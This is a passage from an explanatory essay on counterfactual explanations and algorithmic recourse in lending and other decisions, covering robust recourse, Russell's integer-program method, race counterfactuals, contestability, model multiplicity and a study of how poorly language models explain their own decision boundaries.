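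a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gₓ w

where w holds the model's weights, C the costs of changing each feature, Gₓ the way changes spread from one feature to others, and κ how strongly people respond. The applicant's own record does not appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice.

According to Avasarala and colleagues, Gunnar König and colleagues addressed gaming in 2023 by proposing to use causal knowledge to recommend only actions that improve the person's underlying quality. In 2025, König and colleagues studied when advice remains valid after the data have shifted. Gaming affects whether advice stays valid. If people who reach the target repay as the model predicted, the lender has less reason to move the decision boundary when it retrains the model. If they reached the target by gaming, they default more often than expected, so the lender tightens its rules and the old advice stops working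 for people still following it.

### When the applicant comes back

Lenders routinely retrain credit models, and the rules may change for reasons other than gaming, such as the recessions Barocas and colleagues mention. An applicant who spends a year following an explanation may therefore have to satisfy a model that did not exist when she received the explanation.

The technical answer is robust recourse, which looks for changes that will still work if the model shifts. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 2021 version by Sohini Upadhyay and colleagues that guards against the worst shift within a given range. In the earlier example, suppose the lender thinks it might raise the pass mark from 75 to as much as 80. Robust advice would then be to reach an income of $60,000 instead of $55,000. This protects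 the applicant if the pass mark rises, but if it stays at 75, she will have had to earn an extra $5,000 that she did not need to get the loan.

Even if the model never changes, advice can fail when there are more qualified applicants than places. Ceccon and colleagues imagine four candidates competing for two places. The cut-off turns out to be a score of 0.51, and the two who miss it receive advice on how to reach it. Both reach it and reapply, but two new candidates have entered, and one of the newcomers scores higher. That leaves one place for the two who followed the advice, so one of them fails again.

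Ceccon and colleagues' own method learns how high the target needs to be for the advice to hold over a set number of application rounds. It has to balance how often people who carry out the advice succeed when they reapply against how many people manage to carry it out, since a lender could make its advice very reliable by asking for something almost nobody can do. In simulations, the method balanced these aims better than existing methods did. However, it assumes that features do not affect one another, so it would not have warned the applicant about the new job.

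The alternative to aiming higher is for the lender to commit to honouring its explanation. In the section on future decisions in their published 2018 text, Wachter and colleagues propose only that decision-makers "could contractually agree" to do this, which would leave the choice to the lender. Barocas and colleagues attribute to them the stronger view that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, which the lender must keep even if its model has since changed.

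A promise and robust advice deal with the same uncertainty but place the burden on different people. With a promise, the applicant can stop at $55,000, and the lender takes the risk of lending to someone its new model would reject. This seems fairer, since the lender, not the applicant, controls when the model changes. But few lenders are likely to offer such a promise voluntarily, especially if they expect gaming, because they would have to lend to people who had met its terms without becoming any safer to lend to. A lender with a fixed number of loans to give would also have to reserve some for people who had been promised one.

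The contract's terms would also need care. The explanation holds only if nothing else changes, which is impossible over a year. If the lender took that condition literally, it could get out of any promise because the applicant had grown older. If it ignored the condition, it would owe a loan to the applicant who took the $60,000 job, even though its model had scored her lower than before. A usable contract would have to promise approval at $55,000 provided that she was still in the same job, the condition the original explanation left out.

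## Which of many explanations the applicant is given

Such a contract would bind the lender only to the explanation it had given, though it could usually have given others. Wachter and colleagues hoped to find these by repeating the search from different starting points. In January 2019, almost a year before Barocas and colleagues posted their critique, Russell pointed out that this fails for linear models, which are widely used in industry and score people by a weighted sum. For these models, the function the search minimizes has a single lowest point, so every run ends at the same answer. Russell proposed a method that deliberately produces different answers and returns only records the data format allows.

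### Ruling out impossible records

Credit data mix numbers with codes. In FICO's home-equity data, the feature "months since most recent delinquency" holds either the number of months since the last missed payment or one of three codes. The code −7 means that no payment was ever missed, −8 that there are no usable accounts or inquiries, and −9 that there is no credit bureau record. A change from −7 to −8 is numerically as small as a change from 7 months to 8, but it replaces a clean history with no usable history.

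Statisticians usually split such a feature into several columns, one for the number and a yes-or-no column for each code. Models perform much better on data in this form. But a search that can alter each column freely may switch on all the codes at once, which corresponds to no possible record. Russell adds one more yes-or-no column, d_num, which is 1 when the number applies, and imposes four constraints (given here with small slips in the online version corrected):

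d_num + d₋₇ + d₋₈ + d₋₉ = 1

c = F − l + u

0 ≤ l ≤ (F − L) · d_num

0 ≤ u ≤ (U − F) · d_num

Here c is the number of months, L and U are its lowest and highest permitted values, and F is its default value when a code applies. The amounts by which c falls below or rises above F are l and u. If a code applies, d_num is 0, so l and u must be 0 and c equals F. If the number applies, c can take any value between L and U. Russell calls the region these constraints enclose the "mixed polytope".

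The table applies them to someone who missed a payment nine months ago, with F set to 9.

| Meaning of the record | c | d_num | d₋₇ | d₋₉ | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment 9 months ago | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Never missed a payment | 9 (ignored) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Never missed a payment, and missed one 20 months ago | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No, because c must equal F |
| Never missed a payment, and has no bureau record | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No, because the columns add up to 2 |
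| Half a number and half a code | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Only if fractions are allowed |

The last row satisfies all four constraints. Russell therefore also requires each yes-or-no column to be exactly 0 or 1. That makes the search an integer program, a problem with linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve it. The program looks for the record nearest to the applicant's own, subject to these rules and to

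a · c + a′ · d + b ≤ 0

where c and d now collect the numbers and codes for all features, a and a′ are the model's weights on them, b is a constant, and a score of zero or less is the result the applicant wants. The 2017 formula required a score exactly on the decision boundary. Russell asks only that the record reach the boundary or pass it, because switching a code changes the score in a jump.

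The FICO data have 23 features, which become 56 columns after the split. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues handled race by running their search once for each permitted value. Doing the same for every combination of codes in the FICO data would take about 4 million (4¹¹) runs.

Coherence in this sense is a limited guarantee. It did not rule out the impossible advice about the missed payment, or the stranger fourth explanation on that applicant's list, which requires four credit inquiries in the past six months, excluding the most recent week, while her total for the same six months stays at zero. Each value is valid for its own feature, but no one could have both. The constraints link a feature's number to its own codes but do not link one feature to another. A lender could add a rule that the total must be at least as large as the count that excludes the latest week, but it would need a similar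 rule for every group of related features.

### Forcing the explanations apart

To get a second explanation, Russell forbids the change the first one used and runs the program again. If the first explanation moved a feature to a new number, he no longer lets that number change, though the feature may still switch to a code. If it moved a feature to a code, he forbids that code but allows the others. If it moved a feature from a code to a number, he forbids that move. He drops any new prohibition that would leave no solution, and he stops when an answer repeats.

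Russell tried this on the law-school data from 2017, with a simpler model that predicts whether a student will do better than average. The model predicted an above-average result for one student who was not Black and had an exam score of 39.0 and a grade average of 3.1. The first explanation was that the model would have predicted a below-average result if the exam score had been 33.9. The second was that it would have done so if the exam score had stayed the same but the grade average had been 2.5. The third was that it would have done so if both had stayed the same but the student had been Black.

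The 2017 method showed the bias only in explanations for Black students. Just 6% of the people in the data are Black, so the distance function counted a change to Black as large, and a change in exam score always counted as smaller. Russell's lists also showed the bias for two of the three students who were not Black, both of whom had received favourable predictions. The third had an unfavourable prediction and learned only that a higher exam score would have helped, since being Black would have lowered the prediction further. So the new evidence of bias comes from explaining favourable decisions, which Wachter and colleagues recommended but American credit law does not require.

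The lists also get long. The applicant with the missed payment received nine explanations, the last of which changes eleven features. A similar applicant's final explanation changes the age of her oldest account to 803 months, or almost 67 years. Russell found that later explanations are also less diverse, because they keep the same few large changes and vary the minor ones. He says a full list could overwhelm the applicant, so he advises shortening it.

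Shortening the list of explanations brings back the problem the list was meant to solve. The explanations are ordered by distance, so whoever sets the distance function decides which ones stay on the list. In the law-school example, the explanation that mentions race came third, so a school that showed each student only two explanations would have left it out.

Short lists can still be very useful. One person in the FICO data had a bad score only because an external risk estimate was missing. The explanation gave the value that would have produced a good score, and so identified which gap in the record to fill.

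### What a counterfactual about race means

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the Google researcher Andrew Smart object to the kind of explanation that exposed the bias. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), they discuss Nora, who is told she would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. To judge whether that is true, we must imagine Nora with a different race but otherwise unchanged, and they argue that the main theories of race do not allow this. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power relations make race what it is, so a person's race cannot change while their schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others stay the same. Only the view that race is a biological trait allows it, and Kasirzadeh and Smart reject that view as scientifically outdated.

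This objection is strong against any claim about what Nora's life would have been like, but weaker against a claim about the lender's model. If the model stores race as a 0 or a 1, anyone who can run it can switch the entry and see whether the answer changes, whatever race is. Russell's law-school explanations are claims about a model. They prove that the model uses the race entry, which is reason enough to investigate it. They do not measure how much race affected the student, because race may also have shaped the grades and exam scores that the test holds fixed. A model that never sees race would pass the test and could still disadvantage Black applicants through features that race has affected.

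### More explanations, less secrecy

Barocas and colleagues accept that a diverse list of explanations lets an applicant use what she knows about her own life. They say the same of interactive tools that let people try out changes, such as the score simulator run by the consumer finance company Credit Karma. But they worry that every answer reveals something about how the model behaves, and that someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. They therefore expect firms that want to protect their intellectual property and stop people from gaming the model to give applicants little freedom to explore.

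The critics do not estimate how many explanations would be too many. Russell and his coauthors also assumed a reasonable limit in 2017, so the two sides disagree less about having a limit than about whether a limited set of explanations can be useful. Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the full list from a regulator than from the applicant. The regulator could check the list for explanations involving race while the applicant sees only the first few.

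In *Adequate and Fair Explanations* (2020), Russell himself, with Nicholas Asher and Soumya Paul, argues that a complete explanation may be too complex for people to grasp, so an accessible one has to be partial. They add that partial explanations can hide a model's biases, and they examine how easily one can uncover those biases from the wider set of counterfactuals for a decision. Their concern about hidden biases is close to Barocas and colleagues' complaint about leaving features out.

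### Letting the applicant ask

Wachter and colleagues expected one explanation to help an applicant both contest a decision and change a future one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these purposes usually need different explanations. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know about features she can change, while one who wants the refusal overturned often needs to know about features that should not have counted, such as race or age, most of which she cannot change. The lender also has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself.

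They discuss the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. If Behm learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, he could use that in a discrimination claim. It might be equally true that more work experience would have got him one, but that explanation would be useless for the claim. Even with the first explanation, he also has to show that his illness lowered the result and that it does not affect his work, which he could do because he had earlier job reports.

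Combinations of features make the search harder. A woman who isn't white might still have been refused if only her race or only her gender were different, but accepted if she were a white man. With three protected features there are seven combinations to test, and each further feature roughly doubles the number. Huang and Grote also reject Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal to give the applicant the main reason for the decision. If changing only an applicant's race would have reversed the refusal, they think he should be able to contest it, even if race was not the main reason and a smaller change would also have reversed it.

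They are just as doubtful that counterfactuals help people find plain mistakes in the data, which Wachter and colleagues had treated as a strong case for them. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. An explanation that names the ratio would alert her to the error, but nothing ensures that she gets that explanation instead of one that names her savings. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable. Colorado's new rule for banks takes this approach.

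In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he is told that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that has left him with too much iron. The explanation gives him grounds to object only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not fit him.

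Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could ask about the personality test, then about race. The limit would protect the model and other people's data, and a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help him choose what to ask. This proposal takes the choice of explanation away from the decision-maker more directly than a diverse list does, because the decision-maker's method still determines what goes on the list.

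However, an applicant limited to five questions could not rule out discrimination across three protected features, which takes seven. Case workers also cost money, and counterfactual explanations were attractive partly because they were cheap. Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is acceptable, and they offer the scheme as one possible form of support without testing it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

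So far the model has been fixed and only the explanation has varied. But a lender may train several models that are equally accurate overall yet disagree about particular people. Which model it chooses also determines which explanations are true.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measures how much this matters. One experiment used German credit data and 24 linear models of similar accuracy to test how often a person could win approval by changing their record by no more than a fixed distance.

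| Requirement | Share of people who could meet it |
|---|---|
| Satisfy one model (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| Satisfy every model, with a different change for each if necessary | 64.4% |
| Satisfy every model with one change | 57.2% |

Most of the drop would remain even if these people could make a different change for each model, because for more than a third of them at least one of the 24 models was out of reach. Jabbari's algorithm searches for a change that even the least favourable model would accept, and it came within a fraction of a percentage point of the best possible result. When people could make changes two and a half times as large, it succeeded for 99.7% of them. An applicant can therefore guard against the lender's choice of model, but only by doing more than any one model would require.

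Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, think the lender should carry part of that burden. They study a single model that the lender later replaces. In tests on dozens of datasets, advice more likely to remain valid after the replacement tended to steer people towards records typical of the majority, and it usually widened the gap between groups in how much they had to change.

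Their alternative is for the lender to train several equally good replacements and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If a piece of advice has probability p of working under a randomly chosen replacement, the chance that it works under at least one of k independent replacements is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Advice with a 50% chance of surviving under one candidate model would have an 87.5% chance of surviving under at least one of three. This falls short of a binding promise, but it costs the lender much less, since developers often train many models anyway. However, the formula describes one applicant, and the lender has to pick one model for everybody. Ganesh and colleagues found that some advice still failed under the best available candidate. Two candidates may also preserve the same number of explanations but for different people, in which case the lender would be choosing which applicants'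 advice fails.

### Language models that explain themselves

Everyone in these disputes assumes that the explanation is true of the model. That is safe when a program searches for a counterfactual and checks it against the model's output, but less safe when someone asks a language model for a prediction and then asks it what would have changed its answer.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which Russell coauthored, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used only two to four features, so the researchers could run every possible record through each model and locate its decision boundary exactly. They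 then asked each model for a counterfactual and gave it the altered record in a new conversation to see whether its prediction changed.

| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that reversed the prediction (income task, average of seven models) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Explanations that gave the smallest change exactly (all tasks, average of seven models) | 2.9% | 14.9% |
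| Average excess over the smallest change for o3, as a share of the widest possible distance (income, houses, heart disease; successful explanations only) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

Without further instructions, the models mostly gave explanations that were true but uninformative. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described a house with every feature at the maximum the data allowed in 46% of its answers. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers proposed one too small to alter the model's decision, so the same model would again refuse an applicant who followed such an answer exactly.

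The reasoning models picked the nearest of four records 98% to 100% of the time, so poor arithmetic does not explain their failure. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from one DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. The traces described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Instructing the model to predict its own behaviour raised the share of successful explanations only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

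These figures do not show how well the much stronger models released since then would do. Among the seven, models with greater general ability did not clearly do better. A decision-maker can check a model's explanations by running each altered record through the model again, as the researchers did, and discarding explanations that fail. That would remove the false ones, but finding the smallest change would still take a search like the one Wachter and colleagues described in 2017.
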